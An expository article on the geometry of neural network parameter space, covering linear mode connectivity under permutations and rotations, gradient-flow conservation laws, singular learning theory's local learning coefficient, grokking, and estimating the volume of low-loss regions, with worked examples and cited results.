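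*REPAIR* (2022) reports that in averaged networks the activations vary less with each successive layer, until units in the deeper layers hardly respond to the input. Restoring the normal spread of activations lowers the loss barrier between the two original networks, so part of that barrier comes from averaging itself rather than from mismatched features.

Zhao and colleagues proved that, in a simple case, reordering hidden units lets a path join two solutions, though the path may be curved. In linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices, the solutions form separate pieces according to the signs of the determinants. Swapping two units in a hidden layer flips determinant signs, so if every hidden layer has at least two units, some permutation moves any given solution onto the same piece as any other. The network abx has only one hidden unit, so it has no units to swap.

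Most experiments test two networks at a time. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the conjecture, where the permutation can differ between pairs, from a strong form, where each network gets one permutation that works with all the others. Tests on pairs support only the weak form, but the popular picture of one shared basin requires the strong form.

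### Transformers

Permutations alone are not enough to align transformers, so Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used two more symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They compared attention heads by the matrix products that determine their behaviour, which removes the arbitrary choice of basis inside each head. They also rotated the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Transformers only normalise this vector between layers, so rotating the whole stream leaves the function unchanged if the surrounding weights compensate.

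The procedure first pairs the heads and the feed-forward units and estimates one rotation for the whole network, all from the weights. It then picks random points between 40% and 60% of the way along the line, computes the task loss there and adjusts the pairing and the rotation by gradient descent. Each adjustment still leaves the second network's function intact. The barriers, measured on test data, were:

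| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with the residual stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with the residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last stage hardly changed the pairings. Nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation, so most of it may be possible without training data.

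For the language models, a barrier of 0.41 (in natural logarithms) means that the worst network on the line assigns the correct next token, on a geometric average, about two thirds of the probability that the networks at the ends assign it. Without alignment, the fraction is about 1/77. These GPT-2 models had only six layers and were trained on a collection of books, so the result is weak evidence about models with billions of weights. It also covers only loss. Theus and colleagues didn't test whether the networks along the line work in the same way.

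### Where training can go

A low-loss path may exist without training being able to follow it. In gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, certain quantities never change. For abx with target slope c, the weights move at the rates

da/dt = −2b(ab − c) and db/dt = −2a(ab − c),

so

d(a² − b²)/dt = −4ab(ab − c) + 4ab(ab − c) = 0.

The starting point fixes the value of a² − b², and training then moves along the curve with that value. From (2, 1) the value is 3, so a² can never fall below 3 and a can never change sign. The curve has two pieces, and training stays on the one where it started. The network abx can still learn any slope, because b can change sign. But the output of a·ReLU(bx) can only have the sign of a, so if this network starts at (2, 1), it can never learn to output negative numbers.

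If a² − b² = 0, the curve consists of two lines that cross at the origin. Although the curve is connected, gradient flow can still fail to reach a solution. From (1, 1), with a target slope of −6, it moves along the line a = b towards the origin, slows down and never gets past it, while the solutions lie on the line a = −b.

Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, analyse ReLU networks with any feed-forward wiring. For every hidden unit, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant during training. These constraints confine training to a set that depends on the wiring and the starting weights but not on the data. The set can be disconnected only if some hidden unit has just one incoming or just one outgoing connection.

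Ordinary layered networks rarely contain such a unit unless they have a single output, as is common for yes-or-no questions. Every unit in the last hidden layer then has one outgoing weight. If such a network is fully connected, with several inputs and several units per hidden layer, the set is connected exactly when, for each unit in the last hidden layer, the squares of its incoming weights initially add up to at least the square of its outgoing weight. Nurisso and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect in a network with three hidden units that had to learn −(x₁ + x₂) for positive inputs. Training succeeded when one particular weight started at √3, but could not reach the solution when that weight started at 1, below the predicted threshold of √2.

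The singularities of this set, such as the crossing at the origin in abx, are settings where a group of hidden units has no connection to either the input or the output. Random starting weights almost never give a set that contains a singularity, and gradient flow can't reach one in finite time. A penalty on the weights can change this. In one shallow network, a penalty designed to do so disconnected about 18 of 20 hidden units, which could then be deleted without changing the output.

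The conservation laws hold only for gradient flow on a loss without weight penalties. Finite steps break them slightly, and they don't hold for Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers. The laws also describe where training can go, not where the loss is low, so they neither prove nor refute the conjecture of Draxler and colleagues.

### Equal loss, different mechanisms

Two networks with the same loss may rely on different features of the input. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) created such networks by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images relied on the box, while one trained on the plain images ignored it. To test what a network relied on, they removed the box, moved it to a random position, or kept it and swapped the picture behind it. They call two networks mechanistically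 similar if their losses are unaffected by the same set of such changes.

Curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of network were easy to find. Along each path, the networks switched at some point from one cue to the other, so accuracy on the altered images changed while accuracy on the original task stayed high. The straight line between them crossed a loss barrier, even after their neurons were permuted. Lubana and colleagues argue that, with enough parameters, some low-loss path always exists between two such networks. The existence of a path is therefore not evidence that they work alike.

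Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path exists between two networks, even after accounting for symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms. The narrow networks in *Git Re-Basin* are a difficult case for the conjecture because they were trained on the same task and still had loss barriers between them. Either their mechanisms differed or the search missed the right permutation. Lubana and colleagues also point out that the converse is false. In linear regression, any two perfect solutions are joined by a straight path of perfect solutions, even if the two solutions use different inputs.

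Developers often try to correct a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned the networks that relied on the box using images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. At large learning rates, a loss barrier appeared between the two, and the fine-tuned network learned to ignore the box. The exception was networks trained with a perfectly reliable box in every image. They had learned nothing useful about the rest of the picture, so even fine-tuning at a small learning rate had to build a new mechanism.

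Lubana and colleagues then designed a fine-tuning method that deliberately creates a barrier. Its loss has three parts: the ordinary loss on 2,500 clean images, a term that raises the loss along the path between the new network and the old one, and a term that makes internal activations similar with and without the box. In one test, 60% of the original training images had boxes. After ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate, the network still gave the class indicated by the box for 90.1% of images with a swapped picture. The new method cut this to 8.75%, roughly chance, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 75.8% to 74.1%. The method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when 90% of the images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, had boxes. The network then followed the box for 46.0% of images with a swapped picture, against 30.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

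Barriers also separate language models that use different strategies. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, BERT. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the two sentences share words, but this fails on pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

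The classifiers fell into two clusters. Straight lines between models in the same cluster mostly had low loss, while lines between the clusters had barriers. Models in one cluster tended to treat sentences as unordered sets of words, while those in the other were sensitive to syntax. The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary examples, even though this difference in strategy mattered mainly on unusual ones. Cluster membership predicted performance on the unusual examples much better than the sharpness of the loss around each model did. But the clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples, so the difference in strategy may not be the only thing that separates them.

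The barriers between BERT classifiers were unexpected, because in work on images, starting from the same pretrained model had been enough for straight low-loss paths. More training didn't remove the barriers. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes crossed it during training, but those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it.

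### Moving along these families on purpose

Some methods use the freedom in parameter space to give a network new properties without losing its old abilities. Raghavan and Thomson (2022), in *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths*, begin with the matrix J of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. To first order, a small step v changes the outputs by Jv, so the squared change is vᵀJᵀJv. At each point, their algorithm looks for the step of fixed length that minimises

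vᵀJᵀJv + β v·∇L₂,

where L₂ is the loss for a second goal and β sets its importance. With β = 0, the step changes the outputs as little as possible. In abx, that gives a step in the direction (a, −b), along the hyperbola.

Raghavan and Thomson used this to teach a network that recognised handwritten digits to recognise clothes as well. It reached 89% accuracy on clothes, while its accuracy on digits fell from 98% to 96%. Plain retraining quickly destroyed the ability to recognise digits. In a longer test with 20 successive groups of image classes, the final network scored 82.5% across all of them, against 26.9% for plain retraining. The algorithm had to keep some examples from earlier groups to measure how far the outputs had moved. When the second goal was to remove weights instead, it set 99.1% of a digit classifier's weights to zero, and accuracy fell from 98% to no lower than 96.3%. Behaviour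 is thus only approximately constant along the paths, and the algorithm does not constrain outputs for inputs outside the sample.

The weight surfaces of Benjamin and colleagues let the behaviour vary instead, by making each weight a function of a condition s. For a task that repeats in a cycle, such as recognising images at any angle of rotation, the weights follow an ellipse:

w(s) = P₁ + P₂ cos(2πs) + P₃ sin(2πs).

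Training adjusts the three vectors P₁, P₂ and P₃ to lower the average loss over s. It also limits how far each update moves the whole ellipse, so that learning at one angle doesn't disrupt the others too much. In a test on rotated CIFAR-10 images, the network was trained on only some of the angles. It did better over the full range than ordinary networks of the same kind, including one that received the angle as an extra input, and it kept its accuracy when the training angles were sparser. So a flat ellipse in weight space can hold a useful range of behaviours, at least in a moderately sized image classifier and for a task whose shape is known in advance.

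A third method collects many separate solutions. Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Yet*, treat the network as a particle on the loss surface. They start it at a trained solution, give it a push in a random direction and let gravity pull it downhill. Without friction, it would oscillate around the solutions forever. They therefore add friction that grows with speed and is strongest when the particle moves straight up or down the slope, so it can travel furthest along directions of constant loss. The equation of motion is

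θ″ = −(θ′ᵀHθ′ + κ) grad L − ηθ′,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, κ the strength of gravity, η the friction, and grad L the gradient adjusted for the steepness of the surface.

Jacobsen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the loss, the particle almost surely comes to rest at a local minimum. With enough initial kinetic energy, it can cross a barrier. In abx with target slope 6, every route between the two branches of the hyperbola passes through slope 0, where the loss is 36, so the initial kinetic energy must exceed 36κ for the particle to cross. In a demonstration with seven data points, every sampled network fitted all the points, but their predictions differed elsewhere. Jacobsen and colleagues use these differences to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, and report better results than earlier samplers, especially for inputs unlike the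 training data.

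## How is the degeneracy around a trained network measured?

Trained networks with free directions can still differ greatly in how much room their weights have to move. An obvious way to compare them is to count flat directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, so each zero eigenvalue suggests a direction in which the weights can move freely.

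This count is right when the solutions form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leaves it. In the podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the example of a loss that has ten variables but is the sum of the squares of only eight, so two directions are free.

At a singular point, where solutions cross or the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, the count is wrong. The loss w⁴ has zero second derivative at w = 0, just like a loss that doesn't depend on w, but any change in w raises w⁴. At the origin, the loss a²b² stays at zero if a or b changes alone but rises if both change. Its second derivatives there are all zero, so both parameters are counted as free. This is the loss of the network abx when the target slope is 0, and its two lines of solutions, a = 0 and b = 0, cross at the origin.

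Some measures of flatness use the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is the product of its eigenvalues. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) points out that these measures fail for neural networks, because a single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and its logarithm undefined.

### Volume instead of curvature

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over some two decades, measures degeneracy by volume. Take a minimum w* and a small ball around it in which no setting has a lower loss. Let V(c) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss is within c of the loss at w*. As c shrinks towards zero,

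V(c) ≈ C · c^λ · (log 1/c)^(m−1),

where C is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate.

Four small losses show how this works. The loss w² is below c on an interval of length 2√c, so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the interval has length 2c^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For a² + b² the region is a disc of area πc, so λ = 1. For a²b², let a and b range from −1 to 1. The loss is below c when |ab| < √c. For a positive a below √c, every b qualifies, and for a larger a, b must stay below √c/a in size. Adding up the four quarters of the square gives an area of

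4(√c + ∫ √c/a da) = 4√c (1 + ½ log(1/c)),

with the integral running from √c to 1. The power of c is 1/2 and the extra logarithm makes m = 2. The table gives the share of the interval or square from −1 to 1 in which each loss stays below two tolerances.

| Loss | λ | m | Share below 0.01 | Share below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 32% | 10% |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% |
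| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 33% | 5.6% |

If m = 1, the LLC, λ, is also the total number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved.

For a loss that is a product of even powers, the exponents determine λ. Other losses need a change of coordinates first. If a new coordinate u appears as u^(2k) in the loss and as |u|^h in the volume element, its value is (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest such value. For a² + b², setting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and the area element into |u| du dv. Here k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 1, as before. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic loss (one that equals its power series near each point), so λ is always a fraction for these losses. His theorem does not cover every ReLU network, because the kinks in ReLU can make the loss non-analytic.

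When the loss is quadratic in all d directions, λ = d/2. Degeneracy lowers λ, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. The linear network with four inputs, two hidden units and three outputs has 14 weights, but the set of functions it can compute has only ten dimensions, and at a typical setting of the weights its λ is 5 rather than 7.

Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't affect the LLC. Rescaling a ReLU unit therefore leaves the LLC unchanged, although it can greatly change the curvature. For abx with target slope 1, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the loss curves far more steeply at the second point. At any small tolerance, the band of near-solutions is also about seven times narrower at the second point. The LLC doesn't reflect this difference, which affects only the constant C, but local volume does because it measures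 the region at a finite threshold.

### Trading fit against degeneracy

The LLC matters in singular learning theory because it affects which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner starts with a prior over the weights. After n examples, it gives each setting w a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average cross-entropy loss on those examples. The result is the posterior distribution. If Z is the integral of this product over a region, the region's free energy is F = −log Z, so lower free energy means more posterior probability. Around a minimum w*, and leaving out smaller terms,

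F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n.

A rough argument explains the two terms. Settings whose loss exceeds L(w*) by much more than 1/n contribute negligibly to Z, so Z is roughly e^(−nL(w*)) times the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. That volume is of order n^(−λ), so −log Z is roughly nL(w*) + λ log n.

Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B's, but a λ that is 10 lower. A's worse fit lowers its log posterior odds against B by 0.01n, while its greater degeneracy raises them by 10 log n. The two terms balance at about n = 9,100, so the posterior favours A below that number of examples and B above it. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds switch abruptly, from about 8,000 to 1 for A at n = 8,100 to about 6,600 to 1 for B at n = 10,100. In singular learning theory, such a switch is called a phase transition.

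### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Nobody can compute V(c) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander randomly near the trained network:

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the training loss L(w*).
2. Define a probability distribution over nearby settings, proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The number β, set to 1/log n, weakens the influence of the loss so that the weights can wander further. The number γ sets how strongly the distribution pulls them back towards w*.
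3. Draw samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step uses a small random batch of data, moves the weights by (ε/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)], and adds Gaussian noise of variance ε to every weight.
4. Discard the early steps, during which the average loss is still rising, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Compute the estimate λ̂ = nβ(average loss − L(w*)).

A loss of hw² shows why the formula works. If the pull is negligible, the average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2 for any h. For a loss of w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

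The estimate is most sensitive to the step size ε. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't explore far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the estimate is too high or the weights diverge. To check the step size, Lau and colleagues recommend computing the acceptance probability from a related sampling method, which indicates how large the numerical errors are, and keeping that probability between 0.9 and 0.95. The estimate is also too low if the sampler takes too few steps, and it can be negative if the sampler finds a region with lower loss than the starting point.

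A strong pull γ prevents that kind of wandering but hides flat directions. For a loss of hw², including the pull changes the estimate from ½ to

½ · h / (h + γ/(2nβ)).

Directions with h well below γ/(2nβ) then hardly count, although the true LLC gives each of them a full ½.

The choice of scale affects the definition as well as the estimate. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the coefficient of a region is the lowest coefficient at any of its points. For the loss w²(w − 1)⁴, a ball of radius 0.5 around w = 0 has λ = 1/2, but a ball of radius 2 also contains the minimum at w = 1, which lowers λ to 1/4.

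Deep linear networks provide the best check on the estimator because a formula by Miki Aoyagi gives their exact coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks with random depths and widths, ranging from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. They tuned the sampler separately for each range of sizes, and the estimates closely matched the theory. The exact coefficients tended to fall as the networks became deeper, even though deeper networks have more parameters.

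No such formula exists for the image classifier ResNet-18, so Lau and colleagues could only compare estimates with each other. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, using five seeds for each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLCs and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not have shown these differences.

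### Phases in small models

The toy model of superposition is a small network with more input features to represent than hidden units, so the features must share them. With two hidden units, each feature has a direction in a plane. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that the loss has critical points where these directions form regular polygons. Polygons with different numbers of corners are different phases, each with its own loss and LLC.

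Chen and colleagues tracked the model as they gave a Bayesian learner more data and as they ran more steps of SGD on a fixed dataset. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss fell and the LLC rose in both cases. The free energy formula predicts this for the Bayesian learner, because with enough data the lower loss outweighs the added complexity, but for SGD the pattern has only been observed.

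Murfet told Filan about a similar pattern in transformers with around three million parameters. As these models trained on text, they went through four or five stages that were mostly invisible in the loss curve. Murfet was not certain that such stages matter in very large models.

### Memorising and generalising solutions

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time before suddenly improving. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that the network moves from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising solution with a lower one. Both have a training loss near zero, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC.

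They studied addition modulo a prime p, in which the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches p. Their networks have 2p inputs, p outputs and K hidden units that square their weighted sums. To describe early training, they treat the incoming weights of the hidden units as frozen, so that only the outgoing weights fit the data. If K is larger than 2p − 1 but much smaller than p², the LLC of the memorising solution satisfies

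p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2.

For a typical generalising solution, under certain conditions, they derive

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

The second formula is half the number of dimensions left after accounting for rescaling. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing ones by α² doesn't change the network's output, which removes one dimension per unit.

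In the main experiment, p was 53 and K was 1,024, so the formulas give an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution and about 80,900 for the generalising one. They therefore don't by themselves predict a drop in the LLC. The comparison is uneven because the first calculation leaves out the incoming weights. Cullen and colleagues note that the second formula is only a reference value. If a trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units, that smaller number replaces K. Here, the network would have to use 343 or fewer for the generalising solution's LLC to fall below the upper limit for memorising.

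Cullen and colleagues trained the network from 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC throughout, using only the training data. The averaged LLC curve closely resembled the curve of the validation loss, which is measured on held-out examples. The LLC rose to a peak during the long delay, then fell as validation accuracy improved, while training accuracy barely changed. The pattern also appeared with other values of p, network widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Higher learning rates led to lower LLC peaks and a smaller overall gap between training and validation accuracy.

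In a separate test of the second formula, the final LLC rose linearly with both p and K, as predicted. The dependence on K suggests that a wide network doesn't just learn the small network's solution and leave the remaining units unused.

Cullen and colleagues also tracked an older and simpler measure, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. It followed the LLC closely until the end of the transition, and both peaked before the network generalised. After the transition, the LLC kept falling to a plateau, while the sum started to rise. They suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network further while making the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered. The LLC therefore added information only after the transition.

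### Language models with billions of parameters

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The biggest of these is among the largest models with a published LLC estimate, and one estimate for it took about 3.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor.

They compared the LLC with how far each model could be compressed. One method was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of levels. In a degenerate region the weights tolerate coarser rounding. A rough calculation gives the number of bits needed per weight as

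b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/c),

where c is the increase in loss that one is willing to accept. Urdshals and colleagues allowed an increase of 0.5 and found the smallest sufficient number of levels at different points in training. Over a large range of these checkpoints, the number of levels rose in a straight line with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 for each model, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

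The fit is less conclusive than it looks. The formula predicts a linear relationship with the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the fits use the number of levels itself. The LLC of most models rose smoothly during training, and plotting the number of levels against training time gave similar curves. Other quantities that grow steadily during training might therefore fit well too.

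Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC generally tolerated less compression, but for the largest model the relationship levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight produced the expected pattern, but adding noise of the same size to every weight gave more complicated results. Removing attention heads produced curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

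The absolute values are clearly unrealistic, with estimates in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. Put into the formula for bits, such a value would mean that the largest model needs less than a millionth of a bit per weight, although restricting a weight to just two levels still takes a whole bit. The sampler's settings may be part of the reason. Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates with β = 1/log n, so they used nβ = 30 and a strong pull of γ = 300. In the one-dimensional calculation above, these settings give γ/(2nβ) = 5, so a direction with h = 0.05 would contribute about 0.005 instead of 0.5.

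### Objections and replies

Training differs from Bayesian sampling. In the Bayesian theory, the preferred solution changes as the number of examples grows, whereas SGD usually takes many steps on a fixed dataset. The conservation laws for gradient flow also show that training can be unable to reach some solutions, even those with high posterior probability. Murfet acknowledged to Filan that no rigorous argument extends the theory from Bayesian learning to SGD.

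Defenders reply that SGD can resemble Bayesian sampling. With small steps and small batches, the randomness in the gradients acts like the noise in Langevin dynamics, and under further assumptions the distribution of the weights approaches a posterior in which the data have less influence than usual. One assumption is that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which need not be true of real gradient noise. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the theory only to predict which solution is statistically preferred, and use experiments to study when SGD moves there. This is defensible, but it means the theory doesn't explain the timing of grokking.

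In practice, the estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. When Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler's pull and step size on one trained network, the estimated LLC changed by orders of magnitude. Researchers usually respond by keeping the settings fixed and interpreting only differences between estimates. This assumes that the error stays similar from one checkpoint to the next, which Urdshals and colleagues describe as a hypothesis. Tests on deep linear networks show that the method can be accurate with the right settings, but there is no comparable check for transformers.

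Critics also doubt that the LLC explains generalisation better than older measures do. Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that the explanation is circular. A low LLC means that a solution takes up a lot of room in a particular model's parameter space. Saying that learning favours such solutions doesn't explain why they should also be simple in a wider sense, or accurate on new data.

Lau and colleagues accept this point and give an example of their own. In the model

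f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

let f₁ be a simple function and f₂ a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where λ = 1/2, and f₂ at w = 0, where λ = 1/16. A Bayesian learner with this model would favour the lookup table if both fitted the data equally well. Lau and colleagues think that real networks are different because their weights act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They present this as an intuition to investigate.

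Researchers also disagree about which older theory the LLC improves on. Its advocates often stress that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, but the classic Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension doesn't count parameters either. It is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way, so it doesn't change when several parameter settings produce the same function. Advocates of the LLC reply that the VC dimension describes the worst case. Large networks can fit even random labels, so their VC dimension is too high to explain why they do well on real data. The LLC depends on the data and the particular solution, so it can differ between a network that memorises and one that generalises.

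For Bayesian learners, the theory gives a precise result about generalisation. If the model can represent the true distribution, predictions averaged over the posterior have an expected KL divergence from that distribution of about λ/n for large n. This result applies to new data from the same source as the training data, but not to inputs of a different kind or to networks trained with SGD. Urdshals and colleagues also say their framework can't yet explain the abilities that language models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

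## How is the volume of a behaviour's region estimated?

The LLC measures how quickly the region around a trained network shrinks as the tolerance tightens, but not how large the region is at any particular tolerance. To measure its size, researchers fix a tolerance and estimate how much of the surrounding parameter space falls within it.

Measuring the whole region is usually infeasible, because it can bend, branch and extend forever. Researchers therefore usually measure only the points that a straight line from the network reaches without crossing the threshold. These points form a star-shaped set around the network. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) measured such sets around image classifiers in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. In 2025, a team at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, refined the method to estimate what it calls local volume.

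Huang and colleagues counted a point as inside the region if its training loss was below 0.1. The later team instead averages the KL divergence between the original and changed networks' output probabilities over a set of inputs, and usually sets the threshold at 0.01 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the original network is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, this allows a shift from 50–50 to about 57–43. The KL divergence can be calculated without knowing the right answers. It is also always at its minimum at the original network, whereas the training loss may still fall in some directions from there.

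### From random directions to a volume

The basic estimator has four steps:

1. Pick a direction at random, with all directions in the d-dimensional parameter space equally likely.
2. Move the weights in that direction and search for the distance r at which the loss or the KL divergence reaches the threshold.
3. Raise r to the power d.
4. Repeat for many directions, average the results and multiply by the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1.

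In two dimensions, this means averaging πr². Each thin wedge of the region has the same area as the matching wedge of a circle of radius r, so the average gives the right area for any star-shaped region.

Volume scales with the radius to the power d, so in high dimensions small differences in radius become enormous differences in volume. Huang and colleagues used 3,000 directions per network to compare the regions around good and bad classifiers of house numbers, and found that the regions around the good ones were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. In a network with 270,000 weights, the size of the ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10, a radius 9% longer in every direction would produce this gap.

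### Why typical directions give the wrong answer

Take a stretched ball in 1,000 dimensions, with half its axes of length 1 and half of length 0.01, measured from the centre. Its volume depends on the product of these lengths, so it equals the volume of a ball whose radius is their geometric mean, 0.1. A random direction has roughly equal components along the long and the short axes. The distance to the edge in that direction satisfies

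1/r² ≈ ½ · 1/1² + ½ · 1/0.01² ≈ 5,000,

which gives r ≈ 0.014. The short axes almost entirely determine this distance. Raised to the power 1,000, the error in the radius makes the estimated volume too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

The average over all possible directions would still be right. Most of the volume lies about 0.7 from the centre, in directions very close to the long axes, but a random draw hits one of these only about once in 10⁸⁵⁰ tries. We also can't tell from the samples that these directions are missing, because their values of r¹⁰⁰⁰ typically differ by only ten or twenty orders of magnitude, far less than 850.

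Large overestimates are very unlikely. By Markov's inequality, an average of positive samples exceeds its expected value by a factor of 10^m with probability at most 10^(−m). The estimate is therefore almost certainly no more than a hundred orders of magnitude above the true volume. This error is negligible when the logarithms of the volumes run into the millions, so the estimate is effectively a lower bound.

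The longest radius in the sample dominates the estimate. In 1,000 dimensions, a radius 10% longer than another contributes about 10⁴¹ times as much. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that a small region can therefore look large if one random direction lines up with a rare flat one. Sampling more directions also tends to give larger estimates. But when they compared networks of the same architecture, 50 directions gave the same trends as 500, so they interpret only relative sizes.

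### Looking in better directions

Preconditioning makes the estimator more likely to sample the long directions. In the example, we can stretch the short axes tenfold and shrink the long ones tenfold. The region becomes a ball of radius 0.1, and its volume stays the same because the two changes cancel. Every direction in the new coordinates then gives the exact volume.

The axes of a real network's region are unknown, so the EleutherAI team guesses them from the running average of the squared gradient that the optimiser Adam keeps for each weight. A weight whose gradients have been small probably has little effect on the output, so the estimator uses a preconditioner to tilt its random directions towards that weight, then corrects the volume for the tilt. A bad guess makes the estimator less efficient, but the result is still a lower bound. The team could therefore tune the preconditioner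 by choosing the settings that gave the largest estimate.

On a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, Adam's squared gradients improved the estimate about as much as the diagonal of the Hessian did. The full Hessian contains more information but hardly helped, which surprised the team. This may be because the directions with the least curvature at the centre differ slightly from the directions in which the region is longest. For larger networks, the preconditioned estimates were several standard deviations above most of the ordinary samples, so drawing more ordinary samples would probably not have produced an estimate as high.

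### Keeping the volume finite

Some directions never reach the threshold, such as changes to the weights attached to pixels that are blank in every test image. The region then has infinite volume. EleutherAI avoids this by replacing r^d with an integral along the line:

∫ ρ(w₀ + su) s^(d−1) ds, for s from 0 to r.

Here w₀ is the trained network, u is the direction, and ρ is the probability density of the initialisation distribution, usually a Gaussian. The integral stays finite even if r is infinite. Averaging over directions gives the probability that randomly drawn starting weights land in the star-shaped region before any training.

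This probability depends on where in its fibre the network lies. In the two-weight network abx, straight lines from (1, 1) reach an area of 0.68 within the set of settings whose slope ab is within 0.2 of 1. Fan and colleagues prove that the area is the same from (10, 0.1), where the band of solutions is narrower but the lines reach further along it. Under a standard Gaussian, however, the region reached from (1, 1) has a probability of about 2.6%, while the region reached from (10, 0.1) has less than 0.001%, because it contains only settings with a above 3. All settings with slopes in this range, on both branches of the hyperbola, have a total probability of 5.4%, so the estimate from (1, 1) misses about half of the total and the estimate from (10, 0.1) misses nearly all of it.

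The areas are equal in this special case because doubling one weight and halving the other leaves area unchanged. In general, rescaling changes even the uniform volume. Suppose a ReLU unit has 100 incoming weights, a bias and 10 outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the volume by 2⁹¹. To reduce such effects, Fan and colleagues scale each random direction to the size of the weights in each layer or filter.

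### The probability of a language model

Random weights have an estimated chance of about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) of matching the predictions of the trained language model Pythia 31M to within 0.01 nats, on average over about 11,000 tokens of held-out text. Raising the threshold from 0.01 nats to 1 nat would reduce the exponent only to about 3.3 × 10⁸, according to the power law that the estimates follow.

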